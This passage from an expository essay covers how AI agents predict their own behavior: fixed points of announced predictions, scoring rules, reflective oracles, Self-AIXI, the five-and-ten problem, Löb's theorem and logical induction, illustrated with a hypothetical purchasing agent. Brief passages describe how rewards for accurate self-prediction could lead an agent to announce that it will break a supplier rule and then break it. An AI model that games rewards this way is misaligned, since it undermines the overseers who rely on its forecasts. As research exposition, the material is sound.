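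Two agents can create the same regress by simulating each other. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) illustrate this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each tries to run the other's code before choosing, neither ever chooses.

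### Storing a copy without running it

The difficulty might seem to begin even earlier, since a program that contains its own source code would apparently have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on forever. But this two-line Python program prints its own source code exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The program stores only the template and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. Programmers call this technique quining. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that a program that does any other task can also obtain its own source code this way and use it. Fallenstein and colleagues note that two programs can obtain each other's code in the same way.

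An AI agent doesn't need this technique, because its weights are an ordinary file. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. The purchasing agent could keep a copy of this file on a disk, check its size, send it to another computer or run it on yesterday's offers without causing a regress. A regress starts when the agent runs the copy on the decision it is making now and waits for the result before deciding.

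### Predictions that remain true when announced

Some predictions remain true after the agent reads them and takes them into account. Let $q$ be the announced probability that the agent will break the supplier rule, and let $r(q)$ be the probability that it breaks the rule after reading the announcement. The prediction is a fixed point if $r(q) = q$.

A deterministic contrarian has no fixed point. Suppose it breaks the rule whenever the announced probability is below 50 percent and otherwise keeps it:

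$$r(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } q \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

This agent is certain either to break the rule or to keep it, so only a prediction of 0 or 1 could be accurate. But $r(0) = 1$ and $r(1) = 0$, so both predictions are wrong.

A second agent resists predictions more gradually:

$$r(q) = 0.9 - 0.8q$$

Setting $r(q) = q$ gives $0.9 = 1.8q$, so the only fixed point is 0.5. Suppose this agent breaks the rule 70 percent of the time when it hasn't read a prediction. A prediction of 70 percent would be correct if the agent didn't see it, but announcing it would lower the rate to 34 percent. The only accurate prediction to announce is 50 percent. The correct answer to "how often will you break the rule?" therefore depends on whether the agent sees the answer before it acts.

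The contrarian has no fixed point because its behavior jumps at 50 percent. If $r$ is continuous, it always has at least one. The difference $r(q) - q$ can't be negative at $q = 0$ or positive at $q = 1$, so it must be zero for some $q$ from 0 to 1. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend this to predictions with any finite number of outcomes, such as which of five suppliers the agent will choose.

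A third agent tends to go along with what it reads:

$$r(q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

An announcement of 20 percent leads it to break the rule about 10 percent of the time, and an announcement of 80 percent leads it to do so about 90 percent of the time. Setting $r(q) = q$ and rearranging gives

$$q(2q - 1)(q - 1) = 0$$

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent reads any of these as its predicted probability of breaking the rule, it breaks the rule with that probability, so all three predictions are accurate. The company would presumably want the agent to announce 0, but asking only for an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that answer.

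Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar case in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, a published forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be accurate. A forum post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, suggests that an agent predicting itself makes its real decision by choosing among such predictions. In its example, someone who believes they can improve does so as a result, while someone who believes they can't gives up. A commenter objected that people can correctly predict that they will stay in bed and still wish they wouldn't, so an agent that knows which prediction will come true can't always choose a different one.

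### Rewarding accurate predictions

A developer might reward a system for accurate predictions. A scoring rule awards points based on the probabilities a forecaster states and the outcome. It is strictly proper if the forecaster maximizes its expected score only by stating the probabilities it believes. Most work on such rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

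Without this assumption, a strictly proper rule can reward a false prediction. The quadratic rule is a common example. For a yes-or-no question, with $p$ as the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score is

$$2p - \big(q^2 + (1-q)^2\big)$$

Suppose $r(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q$, whose only fixed point is 0.4. The table compares the accurate announcement with one that the agent will never break the rule.

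| Announced probability | Actual probability | Score if it keeps the rule | Score if it breaks the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0% | 20% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 |

The false announcement scores higher on average than the accurate one because it makes the agent's behavior less uncertain, and confident predictions that come true get the most points. In this example, announcing 0 percent gives the highest average score.

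Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through yes-or-no predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only fixed point doesn't earn the highest expected score. If the effect of predictions varies smoothly and somewhat randomly from case to case, the best-scoring prediction is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

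For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring prediction as close to accurate as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly predictions affect outcomes. But such rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for predictions near two thirds and a few cents for those near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can always make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the quadratic rule, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring prediction and the resulting probabilities. An error that large could overstate the chance of choosing one supplier by 7 percentage points and understate the chance of choosing another by the same amount.

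A scoring rule that leads to accurate predictions can still favor some accurate predictions over others. In the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be accurate, but under the quadratic rule the 10 and 90 percent forecasts score 0.82 and the 60 percent forecast scores only 0.52. The rule favors the two more certain forecasts, but it does not favor the one that protects the bank over the other.

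An agent that predicts itself has even more influence, because it also chooses the action. If the company rewarded the purchasing agent only for accurate self-predictions, the agent could announce that it will buy from supplier B and then do so whatever the price. It would get the same reward for announcing that it will break the supplier rule and then breaking it.

### Correcting the prediction step by step

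These problems arise because the predictor gains from changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some kinds of training avoid this incentive by treating the outcome as fixed at each step. In the simplest version, the developer observes how often the agent breaks the rule after one announcement, then announces that rate next. The table shows the results for the agents described above.

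| Agent | First announcement | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic contrarian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Never settles |
| $0.9 - 0.8q$ | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| $0.2 + 0.5q$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| $3q^2 - 2q^3$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| $3q^2 - 2q^3$ | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

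If the announcements settle, they settle on a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such training could be safer, because the predictor doesn't choose the fixed point to serve any goal. Which fixed point the process reaches may then depend on where it started. In the last two rows, the same agent ends up always keeping the rule or always breaking it, depending on whether the first announcement was 40 or 60 percent.

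Earlier work mostly tried to remove the prediction's influence, for example by asking the AI to predict what would happen in a world where its prediction had no effect. Like a prediction kept in a sealed envelope, this gives a definite answer even for the contrarian, but the answer describes how the agent would behave without the prediction.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to give even the contrarian a consistent prediction, by allowing some answers to be random. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" Writing $O(M,p) = 1$ for yes and 0 for no, its answers must satisfy

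$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer randomly, with any odds.

A contrarian program can use quining to query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - x$. If $1 - x$ were greater than one half, the oracle would always answer yes, which would make $1 - x$ zero. If $1 - x$ were less than one half, the oracle would always answer no, which would make $1 - x$ equal to one. The only consistent value is $x = 0.5$, so the oracle answers at random and the program outputs 1 half the time.

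This avoids the diagonal argument against general predictors, because the contrarian can now learn only that each output has a 50 percent chance, not which one it will produce. Reversing the result of a coin flip leaves that chance unchanged.

Reflective oracles don't solve the problem that several predictions can be accurate. For example, a program might ask the oracle the same question and output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle is consistent whether it answers yes every time, no every time, or yes half the time. These are the same three fixed points as for the agent that goes along with predictions. Many reflective oracles exist, and the definition has no rule for choosing among them.

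Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in games, agents using a reflective oracle to choose their best actions always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. When a game has several equilibria, which one the agents play depends on the oracle's answers.

A program can also use the oracle to find a probability more precisely. The first query tests whether the probability is above one half. Depending on the answer, the second tests whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and each later query halves the remaining range. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that this search needs only a description of the program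 and never runs it. A program can therefore get information about its own output without starting the regress.

### Agents that learn to predict themselves

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a starting probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. The grain-of-truth condition requires the true hypothesis to start with a probability above zero, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Under the logarithmic score, the agent's penalty for each outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of one in 1,000, the agent's total penalty is at most $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ more than that of a predictor that knew the truth from the start, however long the agent runs.

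This condition is hard to meet when the hypotheses are about agents that use the same hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using two agents that each have a list of strategies the other might follow. Each agent works out its own best strategy, which may be missing from the other's list. Adding the first agent's strategy to the second agent's list changes the second agent's beliefs and may give it a new best strategy that the first agent's list lacks. Adding that strategy to the first agent's list can then change the first agent's best strategy. A solution has to be a fixed point, which here means a list that already contains the best strategies for agents who base their beliefs on it.

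Small lists of this kind exist. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who introduced the condition in 1993. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round, or forever, but defects permanently once anyone defects. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, its best response is also on the list. But the list covers only one simple game, and finding a much larger list took researchers more than two decades.

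Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, apply Bayesian prediction to an agent's own actions. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and searches exhaustively for the best plan. Their alternative, Self-AIXI, replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It learns from its past actions what it tends to do, predicts how it will act later, and chooses the next action that looks best given that prediction. In symbols,

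$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $\xi$ is the agent's prediction of its environment, and $\zeta$ is its prediction of its own behavior. $Q$ is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts, with later rewards counting for less.

If the purchasing agent worked this way, it would predict how it usually negotiates and choose its best reply to a supplier on that basis, without first planning every later step of the negotiation. Because it chooses the best reply each time, its behavior can be slightly better than $\zeta$ predicted. It then learns from this behavior, and its self-predictions improve along with its actions. Since $\zeta$ comes from a record of past actions, the agent doesn't have to run a copy of itself making the current decision.

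Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under certain assumptions. One, a grain-of-truth condition, is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers possible. They assumed this without using reflective oracles or constructing a broad set of policies that satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues later constructed such a set, which contains every policy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out, including a suitable version of Self-AIXI's own policy. They left another technical assumption of the convergence proof unresolved.

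Meulemans and colleagues go further by having an agent predict its actions and observations together, as parts of a universe that includes the agent. The agent's own choices can then be evidence about what similar agents will do, so an agent facing an identical copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does. They introduce the Reflective Universal Inductor to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. It is a prediction method for reasoning consistently about universes whose agents use the same method. It builds on earlier work with reflective oracles but is an alternative to them.

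The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) skips some of these predictions and directly predicts how much reward each of its actions will bring. It still faces the grain-of-truth problem, because those rewards depend on what it does later.

### Consistency without low cost

These results prove that self-predictions can be consistent with the behavior they influence, but they don't make such predictions easy to compute. An oracle answers a program's query in one step only because it is defined that way. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that consistent answers exist but doesn't provide a fast way to find them.

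A computer can approximate the answers of at least one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call such quantities limit-computable. A program can produce a series of estimates that eventually approach the right value, but it may never be able to determine how close it is. It might estimate the probability that an agent will accept an offer at 0.9 for a million steps and then change the estimate to 0.2. An agent that has to answer its manager within a minute could not determine whether its current estimate was accurate.

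*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is easier to approximate than the original because it is limit-computable, while the original may be even harder to compute. However, the paper still describes this version as "a computationally unbounded model of intelligence". Catt and colleagues acknowledge that Self-AIXI is incomputable in its fully general form, but they tested a practical approximation. It did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others. This is some evidence that learned self-prediction can replace planning in simple settings, but the approximation doesn't inherit the ideal agent's guarantees.

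For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues give an explicit way to find consistent answers. It applies if the programs ask the oracle only about one another and there is a limit on how often they do so. With $n$ questions and at most $B$ consultations per program, they construct a game with

$$n(2B + 1)$$

players, in which every Nash equilibrium provides a set of consistent answers. For 100 questions and up to 10 consultations each, the game has 2,100 players. Computer scientists generally believe that finding an equilibrium can take an impractically long time in the worst case, even in games with two players. An agent could avoid the endless regress this way, but it would have to solve the game before it could answer.

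## Reasoning about a choice while still making it

Self-prediction can cause trouble even when nobody announces a prediction. While comparing two suppliers, the purchasing agent may work out from its instructions which one it will choose. It then has to evaluate an option it knows it won't take, and some standard decision methods fail in that situation.

### An agent inside the world it reasons about

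*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can pick whichever sequence of buttons leads to the best result. He isn't part of the game, so he never has to reason about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives in the world she is trying to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, and only one of her options will ever happen.

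The purchasing agent is also embedded in the world it reasons about. Its orders depend on weights stored in a data center, and its suppliers may use copies of the same model. If its picture of the world included all of this in enough detail, its own next order would follow from that picture.

This causes a problem for the usual rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value. To evaluate supplier B, the agent needs the probability of each outcome $o$ given that it chooses B:

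$$P(o \mid B) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will choose supplier A, then $P(B) = 0$ and the formula gives 0/0. The expected value of choosing B is undefined, so the agent can't conclude that A is better or worse than B.

Allowing a little doubt makes the value defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore associates going right with being damaged and judges it a terrible idea. Similarly, suppose the purchasing agent thinks it has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing B, and only because of a software fault that would also double the order. B is $1,000 cheaper, but a doubled order would waste $8,000, so B looks $7,000 worse than A. The agent chooses A and never learns that an ordinary order from B would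 have saved money.

### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty can also lead an agent to a definite but wrong answer. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, which look roughly like this:

```
universe():
    if agent() = 10, return 10
    if agent() = 5, return 5

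agent():
    for x and y in {0, 5, 10}, look for proofs that
        (agent() = 5 implies universe() = x) and
        (agent() = 10 implies universe() = y)
    if some proof has x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The universe program pays the agent the amount it takes, either $5 or $10. The agent program first runs a long but limited search for a proof that taking the $5 would pay $x$ and taking the $10 would pay $y$. It can reason about its own code, which it obtains by quining. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10 by default.

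The agent apparently should never find such a proof, since the $10 really does pay more. But if the search is long enough, it always does. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$". Löb's theorem states that

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$ itself. This is surprising because the quoted statement seems harmless for any $P$, yet the system can prove it only when it can prove $P$ anyway.

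Now let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$ and the agent's search is long enough to find it.
2. The proof has $x = 5$ and $y = 0$, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe then pays $5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
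5. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. The agent's proof system can check steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $P$.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Each of these steps is logically valid, but the agent makes the mistake of treating a logical "if" as information about what would happen. It could also prove that taking the $10 implies getting $10, because any conclusion follows from a false condition, but its program acts only on proofs in which the $5 pays more. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it pays.

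Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble picking the larger bill. People manage it easily. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd belief does no harm because she is making the right choice anyway. A language model that compares suppliers in writing doesn't choose by searching for proofs either. The example matters because a precise way of reasoning about one's own actions fails even when the choice is trivial and everything about the world is known.

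### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to make the agent do the opposite of anything it proves about its own action. If it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so it cannot prove what the agent will do, and the circular argument fails. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of the same material, Garrabrant explains that such an agent can, given enough time, correctly prove how much it would get by taking each bill.

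With this repair, the agent can't prove in advance what it will do, which is what someone asking for a self-prediction wants to know. The repair can also fail if the agent checks only some of the consequences of its proofs. In Garrabrant's example, an agent never proves "I take the $5" but does prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2." The rule doesn't cover the longer sentence, so the circular argument can go through.

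Ignoring proofs about oneself doesn't work either. Garrabrant imagines an agent and its twin that run the same code and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent may ignore a proof that it will take the $5 but accept a proof that its twin will. It then concludes that taking the $10 would pay nothing.

Another repair is for the agent to explore, occasionally taking each action at random. Every action then has a probability above zero, so the agent can learn from experience what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

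Exploration requires the agent to do things it has reason to avoid. If the purchasing agent explored on one offer in 1,000 and received 5,000 offers a month, it would choose at random about five times a month, sometimes buying from a forbidden supplier. An agent also can't undo some actions, such as shutting itself off. Garrabrant suggests that an agent could explore very rarely and learn mostly from simulations in which its random draw came out differently. But it would have to assume that nothing else in its environment was also learning from those simulations.

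An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from random actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, so exploration would make stealing look profitable, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

A designer could instead limit the search for proofs. If the search is too short to find the misleading proof, the program above takes the $10, but only because the designer made that the default. A less arbitrary agent looks for any proof about what its actions pay, shortest first, and takes the better action. It takes the $10 in this simple world, where the correct proof is very short. But in a world harder to predict, the correct proof is longer, while the misleading proof stays about the same length because it doesn't depend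 on how the world works. The agent may then find the misleading proof first.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers have argued that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no use. If the purchasing agent prefers supplier A, it should choose A whether it had put the chance of doing so at 30 or 90 percent.

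Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about bets. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it chooses A. It should be willing to pay any price below $1, because it can buy the ticket, choose A, and keep the difference. If the highest price it would pay measures how probable it thinks choosing A is, then it is certain it will choose A. But Levi holds that an agent has a choice only if it considers each option a serious possibility, and an agent certain of choosing A doesn't consider B one. He concludes that the agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own options while deciding between them, although he grants that doing so isn't contradictory.

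Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the argument only shows that bets are a bad way to measure some probabilities. Hájek agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. For example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would change the probability it is supposed to measure.

Hájek also argues that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational. The agent needs time to work that out, and until it does, several options remain serious possibilities. If a perfectly rational agent saw the best option immediately, it wouldn't need to deliberate. This reply seems strong for AI agents, whose reasoning takes thousands of steps. In the maze experiment, for example, the agent's uncertainty before it decided was measurable.

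James Joyce goes further and argues that deliberation requires such probabilities. In his account, as described in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019), someone becomes more confident that they will choose an option as they come to see it as better, and they have decided once they are certain. Because this belief helps to make itself true, they can ignore other evidence about what they are likely to do, such as their past habits. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

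Liu and Price conclude that the two sides disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief about the future, while the tradition Levi belongs to doesn't. Both sides accept that people settle a present choice by considering the options rather than by collecting evidence about themselves.

The thesis also doesn't stop anyone else from making the prediction. Liu and Price imagine a phone assistant that uses its owner's past purchases and restaurant bookings to estimate what the owner will do. The company could run a similar program alongside its purchasing agent. While the agent is still comparing prices, the program could estimate a 70 percent chance that the agent will choose A. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a stronger claim, that even someone with full information about a free agent can't always predict its choice. The contrarian agent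 is an example if it has to read the prediction.

### Expecting to give in to temptation

The dispute matters in practice for people who expect to act badly. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White discusses someone who would like to call their mother on Mother's Day but knows from experience that they will probably say something cruel. They could send an email instead, which would be less warm but also less likely to hurt her.

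Suppose a kind call is worth 10 points, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If the chance of cruelty is $p$, the expected value of calling is

$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$$

Calling is better than an email only if $p$ is below 20 percent. At 70 percent, its expected value is −11.

As White points out, this calculation doesn't conflict with Levi's thesis. The person is deciding whether to call, and the prediction is about a later choice, what to say on the phone. Liu and Price note that Joyce's freedom to ignore evidence also covers only the present choice. Both sides can therefore agree that the person should consider the risk of cruelty when deciding whether to call. Once they are on the phone, though, the earlier prediction gives them no reason to be cruel.

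Berislav Marušić objects that predicting a choice that is up to us is a way to avoid responsibility for it. On this view, someone who might be cruel in a coming conversation should decide to be kind, not estimate the chance of being cruel. White replies that the person may be unable to settle now how they will act, because they expect to abandon any resolution once the conversation starts. They can admit this and still accept that the cruelty would be their own doing.

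White does think such predictions can become excuses. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while it would make him more popular. If the betrayal is certain, telling it now has a higher expected value than waiting, but it still seems wrong. White proposes that people who predict their own failure may act on that prediction to limit the damage, but not to gain something they would have to give up if they were more reliable. Pierre could justify telling the secret now if he would otherwise tell it later, when it would hurt his friend more.

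Similarly, if the purchasing agent predicts that it will break the supplier rule next week under deadline pressure, it can reasonably ask its manager to handle those orders. But the fact that it will probably accept a forbidden discount next week doesn't justify accepting one today.

### Knowing by deciding

People often know what they will do without predicting it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to lose it. Both expect to lose, but the first has considered evidence, such as her opponent's skill, while the second has considered reasons for losing. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire drew this distinction in the 1950s and 1960s.

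In a 1958 passage that White quotes, Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that someone who claims to predict their own future actions with certainty from past experience implies that those actions are to some degree involuntary.

Hieronymi disagrees, arguing that a decision is pointless when it can't affect the outcome, not when someone can predict it. Suppose a close friend confidently tells a woman that she will decide to adopt a child, and she believes it. She hasn't yet decided and still has to think through the reasons. As she does, she may grow more confident in the prediction. She considers the outcome certain, but it still depends on her decision. By contrast, a person with a genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of a fatal illness whatever they do. That outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide.

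An AI system can predict some of its future behavior with little computation by deciding what it will do. If an AI purchasing agent has no view about secret discounts, it can consider the question once, adopt the rule "I refuse any offer that I would have to keep secret", and then predict its response to thousands of possible offers without simulating itself on each one. These predictions rest on a commitment the agent made when it considered the question, rather than on an answer that was already in its weights.

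### When a commitment can replace a forecast

A commitment is useful as a forecast only if the later system acts on it. If a copy of the purchasing agent adopts the rule in a chat with the manager but the working agent never receives it, the copy's statement doesn't affect what the working agent does. The company could solve this by adding the rule to the working agent's instructions.

The later system also has to recognize when the rule applies, for example when a supplier offers a "confidential loyalty rebate" without using the word "secret". It then has to give the rule enough weight to follow it, even when the offer is good and a colleague is pressing it to meet a deadline. If the developer has retrained the model in the meantime, the new version may treat earlier commitments differently.

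The company therefore still needs a forecast, but an easier one. It can measure how often the agent keeps its commitments instead of predicting how the agent will respond to each kind of offer. If the agent kept 190 of 200 commitments in tests, its rate is about 95 percent, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. That figure is a good guide only if the temptations in the tests were as strong as those in real use.

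A commitment also changes the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent would accept secret discounts 60 percent of the time if nobody had asked about them, and 5 percent of the time after committing to refuse them. "I will refuse" is a good forecast once the agent has committed, but a poor guide to what it would have done without the commitment, or to what an identical agent at another company will do if it hasn't made one.

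Hieronymi describes something similar in people. When all is well, a person can decide now what they will do later and rely on that decision. If they have to arrange incentives or avoid the situation, they are treating their later self almost as another person. The purchasing company likewise constrains the agent from outside when it programs the payment software to reject unapproved suppliers. The forecast that no such payment will go through then depends on the software, and the agent's commitment adds little.

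### Trusting a later self without predicting it

A forecast can be useful without specifying any actions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and trusts their later self to handle each movement along the way. Similarly, the purchasing agent might know that it will choose the cheapest approved supplier without knowing which one that is.

Vingean reflection is an agent's reasoning about how a later self or successor, which may be more capable, will behave. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to write about characters much smarter than their author. An agent can't predict exactly what a smarter successor will do without being equally smart, but it may still have good reason to expect the successor to pursue the same goals.

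Standard decision theory can't represent this difference because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its later self will choose the best supplier, it also knows which supplier that is. An agent with limited computing power can know the first fact without the second.

Proving that a later self is trustworthy leads back to Löb's theorem. Suppose that next month's version of the purchasing agent will place an order only after proving that the order follows the supplier rule. Today's version uses the same proof system and wants to prove that every order next month will follow the rule. It can easily prove that each order will come with a proof. It then needs one more step for each possible order, where $P$ means "this order follows the rule":

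$$\Box P \rightarrow P$$

This step raises a problem called the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the step only for orders that it can already prove follow the rule. It would have to check every order itself, and the point of trusting its later self was to avoid that work. If it instead assumed the step for every statement $P$, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

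An agent can prove that a later version of itself is reliable if that version uses a weaker proof system. But that version's successor would need a still weaker system, and so on. Trusting a later version without a proof can lead to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to do a task once might put it off every day, trusting its later self to do it, and so never do it.

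Demski and Garrabrant report that researchers have found ways around these problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for an acceptable result rather than the best one. The obstacle applies to proof, but most trust doesn't depend on proof. A company can trust its purchasing agent because the agent handled 10,000 past orders well. This record is weaker support than a proof, especially if the agent's next version reasons differently or meets new kinds of offers.

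### Probabilities for unfinished reasoning

An agent's response to an offer follows from its weights, the offer and any random draws, but the agent may not have worked out what that response will be. *Embedded World-Models*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it because it assigns a probability of 1 to every logical consequence of what is known.

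One standard defense of probability theory is that someone whose probabilities break its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But an agent with limited computing power can't avoid all such bets, because someone who has worked out more consequences can always find some. MIRI explains that one option is to require the agent to avoid only those bets that can be worked out quickly.

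Garrabrant and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 as logical induction. They imagine a market with a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so the share's price serves as the statement's probability. New proofs arrive each day, and traders buy and sell according to strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

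Suppose the traded statements are of the form "the agent's program accepts offer 1", "the agent's program accepts offer 2", and so on, and the program is deterministic but slow. If the program accepts every offer with a discount above 30 percent, a trader could profit from that pattern until the prices reflected it. The prices therefore come to predict the program's decisions, even if running it on each offer would take far longer. If the program accepts 10 percent of offers and no fast trader can tell which, the prices settle near 10 cents. This doesn't contradict the theorem about general predictors, because the prices can be wrong about particular cases.

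Logical inductors can also handle statements about themselves. Suppose the statement for each day is "my price today is below 50 cents." Any price makes that day's statement either true or false, but over time the prices approach 50 cents, where a small change decides which. These prices resemble the random answers of a reflective oracle, except that an ordinary computer can calculate them.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 80 percent, it would now give the statement at least about 80 percent. It doesn't need to know how it will reach that conclusion, which makes this a form of Vingean reflection. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because it expects its later judgments to be accurate on average and doesn't have to prove that they are always right.

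This takes an enormous amount of computation. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm considers more trading strategies each day and tries possible prices until it finds some that the traders can't exploit. They designed it to prove that logical inductors are possible, not for practical use. Most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The purchasing agent couldn't use it to answer its manager within a minute.

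Logical induction also produces only probabilities, not decisions. An agent that used it to compare suppliers would still need good estimates for the suppliers it almost never chooses, and the inductor has little evidence about those unless the agent sometimes tries them.

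## Whether language models predict themselves better than outsiders do

A logical inductor would need far too much computation to predict the purchasing agent, but the agent itself will answer a question about its behavior in one sentence. Researchers can check such answers against what models do. But a correct answer may reflect only how AI assistants generally behave, in which case an outsider could have given it too.

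A model has privileged access to its behavior if it can predict that behavior better than an outsider with the same information can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to the way people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behavior.

### Turning privileged access into a test

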